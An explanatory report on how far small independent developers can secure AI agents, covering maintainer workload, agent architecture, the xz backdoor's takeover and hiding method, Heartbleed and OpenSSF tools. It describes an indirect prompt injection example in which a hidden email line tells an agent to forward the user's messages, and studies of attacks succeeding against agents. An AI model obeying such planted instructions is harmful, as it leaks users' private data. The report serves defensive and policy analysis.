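# Security and safety of AI agents built by small independent developers

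## What small agent developers build and what they can promise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval for each step. It may answer email, edit files or run commands on its user's computer. Large companies sell agents, but individuals and very small teams also write them, often without pay, and publish the code for anyone to use. OpenClaw, which began as one person's project in November 2025, is the best-known example.

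These programs hold their users' passwords and act on their accounts, so a hobbyist's mistake can delete all of a stranger's email. How much protection can a developer with no staff promise users, and should shared infrastructure, funding or liability rules provide the rest?

In this report, a small independent developer is an individual or a team of a few people who publish an agent without dedicated security staff. A maintainer is someone with the authority to accept changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. In small projects, the developer and the maintainer are usually the same person.

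### How many projects rest on one person

Most open-source projects have a single maintainer, as far as anyone can count. Open Source Security (2025), a blog, analyzed an earlier version of ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software. Of the 11.8 million projects listed, about 7 million had one maintainer and another 4 million had an unknown number. Excluding the unknowns, the single-maintainer share is roughly nine in ten. The current index lists 12.1 million packages and 1.9 million maintainers, so many people maintain several packages.

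Presumably hardly anyone uses most of those 7 million. But single maintainers are common among popular software too. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, about half of the roughly 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads in a month had one maintainer.

Many widely used open-source projects also rely on only a few developers. sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet* examined the change histories of 23 widely used programs and libraries, including the sudo command and the SQLite database. It found that 11 had only one or two regular contributors, meaning people who made at least ten changes between October 2025 and October 2026. The 23 were hand-picked, so the fraction does not carry over to open source in general. Eight of the 23 had no grant or sponsorship in the four public funding sources checked, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects*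 (2026), though those sources would not show private contracts or salaries. Census III, a much larger study, found that in 64% of the most-used projects, four or fewer developers wrote 80% of the changes, as Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reported.

The usual figure for how many maintainers are unpaid comes from a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers itself. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* splits that group into the 44% of all respondents who would have liked some money and the 16% who did not want any. Another 24% did the work as part of a salaried job. On a differently worded question, only 47% were unpaid, probably because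 some people who receive token sums still think of themselves as unpaid. The sample may also overrepresent paid maintainers, since 19% of respondents had income from Tidelift.

Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow established security practices, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. Pay may not be the cause, since an employer that pays for maintenance may also require the security work. Only about 40% of the survey's respondents had heard of the main security frameworks.

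None of this is about agents in particular. The closest thing to a census of agent projects is research on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 131,727 recently active MCP-related projects with code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. To exclude toy projects, the study kept any with at least three stars (users' bookmarks), three contributors or 50 recorded changes. That left 33,319, of which only 3,703 met all three conditions. The paper also cites an earlier study of 2,297 working MCP programs, which had a median of four active contributors. The typical project therefore seems to be the work of a few people, although the thresholds do not show how many projects have only one developer.

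### The parts of one agent

A developer working evenings might publish a personal agent that a user installs on a laptop. The agent reads email, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and installs add-ons called skills. The user could ask it from a phone to find a plumber's invoice and enter the amount in a budget spreadsheet.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in agents of this kind. The harness, the code around the model, sends the model the user's message along with the standing instructions, any relevant memory and descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model returns a structured request, such as a mailbox search. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which returns its next request. This repeats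 until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

| Part | What it does in this agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | Usually an AI company, through paid access |
| Harness | Runs the loop, stores memory, sets permissions | The developer |
| Tools | Search mail, write a file, run a command | The developer, building on other people's libraries |
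| Skills | Explain how to do a job such as filing expenses, sometimes with code attached | Often strangers, through a marketplace |
| Credentials | Open the mail account and the model account | The user, who hands them to the harness |
| Host computer | Holds the files and the network connection | The user |

The developer may write only a small part of an agent. Nanobot, one of four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines, short enough for one person to write and another to read. Others supply the rest, and the developer may not know what it is. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or with one on the user's own machine, according to *ASTELD* (2026). Two people running the same release may therefore be running quite different agents. Testing against all of those models costs money. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out in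 *Position* (2026) that open-source harnesses use the best models through metered access, which costs several times as much as a subscription to the model company's own product.

Skills are the part of an agent least like ordinary software. A tool is a program with defined inputs, while a skill is mostly written advice. The model chooses which tools to call as it runs, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. Some skills also include programs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's harness gives a loaded skill the same trust as the agent's operator.

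*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found OpenClaw's keys and access tokens in a file inside the agent's own directory. If the imagined agent stores its credentials the same way, and its shell tool can open any file on the laptop, the agent can read them. The developer might add a standing instruction never to open that file, but the instruction is just more text in the model's input, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override it.

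### What can go wrong, and the words for it

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The harness adds the email to the same list that holds the user's request. If the model follows the hidden line, that is a prompt injection, meaning the model has treated text in material the agent reads as an instruction. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, calls this form indirect because the attacker plants text where the agent will retrieve it and never talks to the agent.

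Prompt injection has no complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but the NCSC considers language models "inherently confusable". It therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and perhaps not to use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Newer models do resist well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks in the company's October 2026 figures, as reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About three in a hundred attacks still succeeded, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

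A supply-chain attacker can reach users without fooling the model. If someone steals the password the imagined developer uses to publish releases, or corrupts a library that the email tool depends on, every user who updates installs the attacker's code. A poisoned skill works the same way. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a real case in which attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions of Ultralytics, an AI software package, that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers of other projects reported the problem after they detected mining in their own applications.

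Other flaws are ordinary bugs. Suppose a researcher finds that the agent's shell tool runs a command hidden in the name of an email attachment. She reports it privately, which opens a draft security advisory, a record of the flaw. If the flaw is real, the developer fixes it and publishes the advisory, listing the affected and fixed versions. If not, the developer closes the draft. A published flaw can also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue. The user's security scanner can use that entry to recognise the vulnerable version on the laptop.

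A sandbox limits the damage from all of these. It is an enforced boundary, such as a container, that restricts which files, programs and parts of the network the agent can reach. If the imagined agent runs in a container that holds one working folder and can contact only the mail server and the model provider, an injected command to copy the user's tax returns fails even if the agent tries to carry it out, because the tax returns are not in the container. An injected email can still misuse the agent's ability to send email, which the agent needs for its job.

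All of that concerns security, which is resistance to an attacker. Safety is about whether the agent does harm when nobody has attacked it. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes ten years of photographs, that is a safety failure rather than a security flaw, and a CVE number would be ill-suited to recording it.

### Four questions, and what would count as an answer

A user who wanted to know what the developer's word was worth could ask:

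1. Is the released code what the maintainers meant to ship?
2. What can the agent reach?
3. How does the agent behave?
4. How fast do the maintainers fix flaws?

Good evidence for the released code is a public record that traces the package back to its source. An automated service builds the release from the published source and uploads it with a short-lived credential (trusted publishing), so there is no stored password to steal. If the build is repeatable, an outsider can rebuild the package and check that it matches. One person can set this up in an afternoon or so, but can't provide a second reviewer for every change. The record also covers only the developer's own code, so each library it depends on needs its own evidence.

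A small developer can get closest to a real guarantee by limiting what an agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce the limit whatever the model produces. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC also favours deterministic safeguards on a model's actions, rather than only trying to keep malicious content out. The evidence to look for is a list of the files, accounts and network addresses the agent can reach, and a record of outsiders trying to get past the limits.

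Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks against four agents on virtual machines, using an operating system monitor to record whether a forbidden file write or network connection occurred. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Each agent was vulnerable to at least seven of the attacks. Nanobot blocked all five attacks aimed at sandboxing, which is impressive for such a small program, but the researchers had to switch on its sandbox, which is off by default and works only on Linux. Promising that an agent has a sandbox is therefore much weaker than promising that it runs in one by default. None of the four agents prevented an attacker from reading another user's session or from sending messages to outsiders.

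Developers can make only statistical claims about how an agent will behave. A useful report would name the model and its version, describe the tasks and give the number of failures. No failures in 300 independent runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in a hundred, and that assumes the tests resemble real use. The result no longer applies when the user picks another model or installs a new skill. A stronger model also does not make up for a weak harness. When Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on the security-focused agent IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, some after changes to the wording.

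This sort of testing never ends, which is hard on volunteers. Tan and colleagues argue that safety work on openly released models needs sustained investment that volunteer communities "cannot reliably provide". An agent developer who repeats the tests for every new model has the same problem on a smaller budget.

Speed of repair is the easiest of the four to check, since advisories and releases carry dates. The gap between report and fix over a year or two is better evidence than a stated policy. It also matters whether a second person can publish a fix while the first is ill. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 40.9% of MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) had an update in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had seen no activity for more than a year. Some of the inactive servers may be finished, but if a researcher reports a flaw in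 one, nobody may read the report. The public catalogues can also lag. Nguyen and colleagues cite a delay of up to 392 days before a flaw appears there, so users who rely on a scanner to alert them may wait a long time.

### Guarantees and best efforts

A guarantee obliges a developer to provide a repair, a refund or damages if the software falls short of what was promised, while a best-effort promise only obliges them to try. Open-source licences normally offer neither. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies software "as is", without warranty of any kind, though European product law can override such a clause in some circumstances.

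That is the legal starting point, and some maintainers treat it as the moral one too. They see the software as a gift that users have no right to complain about. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Who Is Open Source About?*, disagrees. He has no patience with users who demand that volunteers meet their personal needs for free, but he thinks that publishing software creates a long-term, mostly unspoken relationship with its users, and that maintainers should be clear about what that relationship involves. He does not yet know what should follow when a maintainer lets users down.

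His argument applies more strongly to agents than to most software, because users hand over their passwords based on what the developer has written. It also suggests which promises the imagined developer can make. Neither the developer nor the company that trained the model can promise that the agent will never leak an email, but the developer can promise that the sandbox is on by default, that every release comes from the public build service, and that a notice will go up on the project's page if nobody is reading security reports any more.

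## The xz backdoor: how an attacker became co-maintainer

All of those promises depend on the honesty of whoever publishes the releases. In early 2024, two people could publish releases of XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression programs for Linux and similar systems, and one of them was an attacker. The attacker published two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of other people's computers. XZ Utils is not an AI agent, but the case shows in unusual detail how a stranger can take over a one-person project by helping with it.

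### A stranger who did the chores

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, with some help, and then maintained the software almost alone. Linux distributions, which are complete systems built around Linux, came to rely on it. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu distributions used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Yet in *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted only about ten active members in the project's chat channel.

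On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch, or proposed change, that added a settings file for text editors. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses public records to reconstruct what followed. Tan's next patches look harmless even in retrospect, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022. Tan's change to another project, libarchive, looks worse because it replaced a function with a less secure one. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues were unsure whether that change was related to xz (*On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques*, 2024).

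In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and told him that "the community desires more". By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

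Kumar and Ens were probably invented identities. The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. But Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence that one group ran them all is circumstantial.

By the end of 2022, Tan was accepting changes into the code. Tan published a first release in March 2023 according to Cox, or in December 2022 according to Przymus and Durieux. Tan also became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed data, and Collin confirmed to Google that Tan was a maintainer. Tan wrote the announcements, answered users' questions and later moved the website to a host that Tan controlled. Most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translations. The takeover would have been hard for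 Collin to recognise because much of it was real work that he needed someone to do.

### From a test file to the login server

An open-source project's repository is the public record of its code and every change to it. But many distributions built xz from a release archive, a bundle that the maintainer prepares for each version. These archives often contain generated build files that are not in the repository, so differences between the two are normal. Tan put part of the backdoor in the repository and the rest in the release archive.

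On 23 February 2024 Tan added compressed files containing the scrambled backdoor to the repository, supposedly to test how xz handles valid and damaged data. The project had long kept such test files, many of them made by hand, and according to its notes they had no more readable source. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, with an altered build script that existed only in the release archive. When a distribution compiled the software, the script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma, the part of xz that other programs load.

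The script did this only under certain conditions, which Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, listed in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The build had to be for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, use the standard GNU tools and produce a package for Debian or the Red Hat family of distributions. A developer who compiled the repository's code on their own computer got a copy without the backdoor.

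The target was OpenSSH, the server program through which administrators log in to machines remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. The modified version loaded a systemd library, which loaded xz's library, liblzma. The backdoor ran while OpenSSH was starting up. It used ifunc, a legitimate feature for choosing the fastest version of a function, and replaced the function that checks login keys. Anyone holding the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine with full administrator rights, without logging in.

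An account called Hans Jansen contributed the ifunc code in June 2023, and Tan then arranged for OSS-Fuzz to exclude it from testing. Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether Jansen's patches were part of the plot. But the account returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the second backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

### Thirty-three days

Debian added 5.6.0 to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and to its "testing" branch on 5 March. Fedora shipped the backdoored software in its development version and in the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible, a news site, also listed notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo. Arch and Gentoo had not modified OpenSSH in the way the attack required, so the backdoor had no route to the login server on those systems. The public record does not show the bad versions spreading widely to stable Linux systems, according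 to BTW Media, and Fedora found no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor there.

Other developers nearly disrupted the attack. On 29 February, someone proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. This would have cut the backdoor's path to OpenSSH. The systemd developers accepted the change on 5 March, but distributions had not yet adopted it. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's systems at the exact point where the backdoor started. Tan published a sham fix, then replaced the test files with new versions, saying these would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March.

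Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had seen the Valgrind errors too. He had also noticed that logins to his Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to liblzma. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found that the project's own releases had been compromised. On 28 March he privately warned Debian and other distributions, and published his findings the next day. Cox's article, *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, estimates that within a few more months the compromised server would have been running in sensitive places worldwide.

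The fix reached users quickly, but the cleanup took Collin much longer. Debian went back to an older version on the day of Freund's warning. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Tan's and did not restore it until 2 April. Collin then had to review almost three years of changes, eight of which turned out to be malicious, and he published clean releases on 29 May. He writes on his project's page, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), that he had kept sole access to the original website and code server. This let him move the project back there and disconnect the web address that Tan controlled. Small developers can take the same precaution with almost no effort.

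Two weeks after the discovery, Fortune (2024) reported that nobody knew who Tan was, though a state had probably sponsored the operation. Lins and colleagues also suspected a sophisticated organisation with steady funding, because of the attack's duration and complexity.

### Valid signatures on bad releases

Tan was entitled to publish releases and signed the malicious archives with Tan's own key, so every signature check would have passed. A signature proves that a file came from the holder of a key and has not been altered since, which helps against someone who breaks into a download server but not against a malicious maintainer. Two-factor login and trusted publishing have the same limit. They make it harder to steal a maintainer's release credentials, a danger the Cline case illustrates, but Tan already had credentials. The signatures did later let investigators separate Collin's archives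 from Tan's.

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, Kekalainen (2025), a Debian developer, audited the package and concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have caught the backdoor. New build files of this type appear all the time, and their code is close to unreadable. The only clue he found was the version number in the script's header, which was 30 instead of the genuine file's 3.

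Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor if everyone had started from the same poisoned archive, because, as Lins and colleagues point out, they would all have got the same poisoned program. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) therefore proposes building the software twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Malka tried this on the bad release in NixOS, the distribution he helps develop. The two copies matched because the backdoor did not target NixOS and had never switched on there. When he changed a setting to imitate a Red Hat-style build, the copies differed, and the one from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The check would probably have exposed the attack if Debian or Fedora had been running it.

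A simpler remedy is to stop using handmade archives. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on and found that only ten used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. Vincent Bernat objected on a Debian mailing list, in the thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), that under such a rule an attacker would have put the whole backdoor in the repository. He is probably right that Tan would have tried. But as another participant replied, the script would then have been where other developers read and test the code. Every change there also has a date and an author.

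### Reviewers and money

The safeguard people ask for most is a second reviewer. xz nominally had one, but it was Tan, the attacker. Collin examined some of the suspicious changes. He reworked Jansen's ifunc code himself, and Cox thinks he probably missed a deliberate typo that disabled Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do. Nobody seems to have reviewed the poisoned test files. Kekalainen thinks another xz developer might have noticed that the test data was added without a test that used it.

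A rule requiring approval from someone independent of both maintainers would have had a decent chance of stopping the attack. But Collin would probably have struggled to find that person in 2023, when the most eager volunteers around him were quite possibly all working for the attacker. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes having several outside parties certify a component before others rely on it. That would relieve the maintainer of finding reviewers, but the reviewers would need to check more than who is making a request. Google's OSS-Fuzz had an approval process, yet Tan's request to leave out the ifunc code passed quickly because an automated check recognised Tan as an xz maintainer.

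Lins and colleagues also consider identity checks. Debian's package maintainers meet in person and inspect each other's identity documents before they vouch for a new member's key. Such checks would stop most people from inventing an identity like Jia Tan, but they would be less effective against a government that can issue real passports. Publishing maintainers' names could also endanger people who write privacy tools under hostile regimes.

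The attack began with Collin's exhaustion, which strengthens the case for paying maintainers. Maintainers who are paid for their time have less reason to hand sensitive jobs to a stranger, and Lins and colleagues add that they are more expensive to bribe. Fiona Krakenbürger, co-founder of the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government-financed programme that pays for work on open-source infrastructure, said in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* that money is only part of the solution. Money would not necessarily have improved Collin's health, but enough to hire a vetted second maintainer might have prevented the attack. Collin did not open an account for donations until January 2025, and Finnish fundraising law keeps him from accepting any from people in Finland. Since the attack, xz has gained a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor to xz and Gentoo.

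The easiest defence was probably the change to systemd's library. Making it didn't require anyone to suspect Tan, only to decide that a login server should not load compression code it didn't use.

### Other projects that strangers tried to join

In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, announced that it had rejected a similar approach. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam describe a series of emails under different names but with overlapping GitHub-linked addresses. The senders wanted the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and to make them maintainers, although they had done little work on it. The foundation gave them no access. It also spotted the pattern in two JavaScript projects it did not host, and alerted the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

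The alert, which OpenJS issued jointly with OpenSSF, an industry security foundation, lists warning signs such as false urgency and praise from other unknown accounts. It also advises maintainers to notice when a conversation makes them feel inadequate. This is good advice, but Collin would have had trouble applying it to Tan, who was friendly and useful while other accounts bullied him.

These approaches do not prove that the xz attack led to more such attempts. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told DFRLab that people had probably just begun to look for them. He noted that attackers had become maintainers before, simply by asking overworked owners for the role.

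### Openness or luck

Tobie Langel, an OpenJS board member, argued in the same DFRLab discussion that open source "saved the day", because an outside engineer could never have investigated a closed product this way. Aeva Black of CISA agreed that the open-source model had worked. Scott was less comfortable, because public code is safer only if people look at it, and he worried about how often detection depends on a single analyst.

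The sequence of events mostly supports Scott. For 33 days anyone could read the test files and download the archive, and no one is known to have recognised the attack by doing so. Freund started from a delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Kekalainen thinks that without the delay the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years. Once Freund was suspicious, openness let him trace the problem from a slow login to a particular line in a build script without asking permission. Distributions also helped by giving new software to willing testers first. But a developer deciding what to promise users cannot count on someone like Freund being among them.

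### What a young agent project shares with xz

A popular agent may be in much the same position as xz, with one tired owner, a long queue of unanswered requests and plenty of strangers offering to help. Language models also make a long deception like Jia Tan's easier. Tan built a reputation largely through documentation and translation, apparently with automatic tools, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the effort further. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* makes a similar argument about AI and open source in general. An attacker could now plausibly run several fake contributors at once, each in a different project.

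The main difference is time. Tan spent two years and four months on xz before releasing the backdoor. In a six-month-old agent project, someone who has contributed for three months is a veteran, and the owner has no long record to judge them by. The xz project was also old, stable and slow to change, so a sudden push for distributions to update was at least a little odd, whereas it would seem normal in a project that publishes every few days.

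Agent users may also lack the delay that protected most Linux users. Debian and Fedora held the new xz in their test channels, but if people install an agent straight from a package registry, a bad release can reach them the same day. The attacker's job is also easier because an agent's harness already holds passwords and runs commands, whereas Tan needed a roundabout path from a compression library to a program with that kind of access.

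Unlike xz, an agent harness written in JavaScript or Python seldom needs handmade binary test files or thousands of lines of generated build script, the two places where Tan hid the backdoor. Its owner can refuse both and let a public service build every release. A malicious change would then have to be in readable code, although an owner who accepts dozens of strangers' changes a week might still miss it.

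## From Heartbleed to OpenSSF: shared money and shared tools

Ten years before the xz backdoor, an honest mistake in OpenSSL led large companies to start paying for open-source security together. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers. Much of the web depended on it, but like xz, it was understaffed.

OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature for checking that a connection was still alive. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. OpenSSL never checked that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the letter plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Krawczyk explained in Digital Trends that this could include passwords, credit card numbers and emails. The flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014, about two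 years after the faulty code shipped.

A second developer had reviewed the code before release. The Register (2014) quoted Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, as saying that the reviewer also failed to notice the missing check.

OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of them full-time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* It had received $2,000 in donations the year before. The rest of its income, which had never passed $1 million a year, came from consulting and support contracts. Steve Marquess, who raised its money, wanted at least six full-time developers who wouldn't have to seek commercial work. In ACM Queue, Poul-Henning Kamp calculated that $2,000 bought about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. His calculation leaves out the contract income, but that mostly paid for work customers wanted.

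### From an emergency fund to a permanent one

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative on 24 April 2014. Technology companies pooled money, and a steering group of backers and developers chose which projects to support. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* named OpenSSL as the first candidate for support. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the fund had reached $5.4 million by the end of May.

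OpenSSL got two developers on three-year fellowships and used donations and its own revenue to pay two more. Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that these four full-time people were one reason OpenSSL was suddenly publishing so many security fixes. A rise in published flaws can therefore mean that a project is healthier, which complicates most attempts to measure what the money achieves.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) started within the Linux Foundation in 2020 and took over the initiative's badge for projects with good security practices. It also writes standards, runs free courses and develops tools. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its latest, lists 117 member organisations and $663,248 in grants to 14 of its own technical initiatives, up from $100,000 for five initiatives the year before.

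Most of the money for other people's projects comes through a sister fund, Alpha-Omega. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. It pays for security engineers, audits and better release tools. Its 2024 total is unclear. Alpha-Omega put it at nearly $4.5 million, but OpenSSF put it at nearly $6 million in another version of the same post. In 2025 the fund gave $5.8 million to 14 projects.

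Fourteen is very few beside the 500,000 projects for which OpenSSF calculates a monthly "criticality score", but the comparison is a little unfair because many recipients are organisations that look after lots of software. In the third quarter of 2025 they included the Apache and Eclipse foundations (Alpha-Omega, *Quarterly Report Q3 2025*, 2025). Such organisations also suit the fund because Alpha-Omega (2024) wants its grants to lead recipients to hire security staff from their own budgets, and a hobbyist has no budget for this when the grant ends.

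The xz backdoor gave funders another reason to act, and AI then gave them a more urgent one. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The money is mainly for helping maintainers cope with AI-generated security reports. Alpha-Omega had already made more than $20 million in grants since 2022.

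Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve that problem. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's technology chief, explains why in Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026*. A maintainer can deal with a well-formatted report within hours, but a rambling AI-written one takes two to eight hours. Ten of those a week would fill between half a full-time job and two full-time jobs.

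Alpha-Omega has responded mainly by paying for "security engineers in residence". Since May 2026 it has funded 26 of them in 11 software communities, including those around Rust, PHP and Node.js, according to its *SEIRs*. They check reports before passing them on and help write fixes. In Drupal, a system for running websites, the funded team helped volunteers publish 256 advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will handle about 7,300 findings in total over six months, but it extrapolated that figure from two-week surveys.

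*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes a better measure of such help, the number of accepted fixes per hour of the maintainer's time. By that measure, a donor who sends a volunteer 50 unverified bug reports may be doing harm.

### What the shared tools can check

Only a few are selected for grants, but anyone can use the shared tools. Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool, examines a project's public repository, scores up to 18 practices from 0 to 10, and computes a weighted average. It checks for things such as a security policy, automated testing and unfixed known flaws.

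Scorecard checks whether someone reviews changes before they are merged and whether contributors come from at least two organisations, and a solo developer will struggle with both. Another check requires the project to be at least 90 days old, so a new agent fails it however well its owner maintains it.

Sigstore lets developers sign software without guarding a permanent key. The developer, or an automated build service, proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a fresh key and expires within minutes. The signing tool signs the release, discards the key and adds a record to a public log. Users can check the file against that record, and maintainers can search the log for releases they never made. According to OpenSSF, the log recorded 5–6 million distinct identities in January 2025 and 14–15 million in September.

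SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a file was made, which a signature does not show. The build service issues a signed statement, called provenance, naming the source code, the version and the build instructions it used. The basic level requires only that this statement exist. The next level requires a hosted build service, and the one above it requires that service to resist tampering by the project's own developers. These requirements would not stop an attacker from putting malicious code in the repository, and neither would the ban on handmade archives proposed after xz. A version of SLSA from late 2025 therefore adds a track for the source code itself, whose top level requires a second person to review each change.

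The other two tools protect the account that publishes a package. PyPI, the main registry for Python code, has required all users to use two-factor login since January 2024. npm began requiring it for the maintainers of its most popular packages in 2022 and has since tightened its rules more widely. Two-factor login stops an attacker who has only a stolen password, but a fake site can collect a one-time code as well. In September 2025 a phishing email tricked an npm maintainer this way, and attackers released malicious versions of packages with billions of weekly downloads. Hardware security keys resist this kind of phishing because they check the site's address before responding.

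Trusted publishing replaces the stored password with a short-lived credential and needs setting up only once. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and build process may publish the package, and at each release the build service proves that it is running that process. PyPI introduced this in 2023. OpenSSF helped bring it to npm and two other registries in 2025, and Alpha-Omega reported its arrival on Open VSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors, in October 2026.

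| Tool | Which question it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Released code and speed of fixes, both indirectly | Whether the practices work |
| Sigstore | Released code | Whether the signer is honest |
| SLSA provenance | Released code | Whether the source is safe |
| Two-factor login | Released code | What the account's real owner does |
| Trusted publishing | Released code | Who can change the build process |

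All five concern how a developer makes and publishes software, and have almost no bearing on what an agent can access or how it behaves. An agent could have flawless provenance and a high Scorecard score and still run with full access to its user's laptop. OpenSSF has also worked on signatures for AI models, which NVIDIA has adopted for its catalogue. Users can check these signatures to confirm that they have the intended model file, but not that the model will ignore instructions in a stranger's email.

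### Whether money and good practices lead to fewer flaws

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied 146,951 npm packages. They split the packages at the median Scorecard score and matched high scorers with low scorers of similar age, size, popularity, contributor activity and number of dependencies (other packages they rely on). The high scorers had on average 1.9 fewer known, unfixed flaws, including flaws in their dependencies. Across all packages, the average was 16.4 flaws and the median was one. High scorers also updated their dependencies sooner.

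However, high scorers took about 75 days longer to adopt a fix for a vulnerable dependency once one was available, against an overall average of nearly three years. Zahan and Williams had repair data for only 15% of the packages. High scorers were faster among larger, newer projects with more contributors and slower among small, old ones. The researchers suspect that the practices themselves take up time that small teams don't have. If so, telling a solo developer to adopt every practice on the list could delay the most important fixes.

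Matching cannot account for things nobody recorded, such as whether someone pays the developer or how much the developer cares about security. The link with fewer flaws may also be partly circular, because one of Scorecard's checks counts unfixed flaws. The sample contained only packages that other packages depend on, which would exclude many agents, since people run them rather than build on them.

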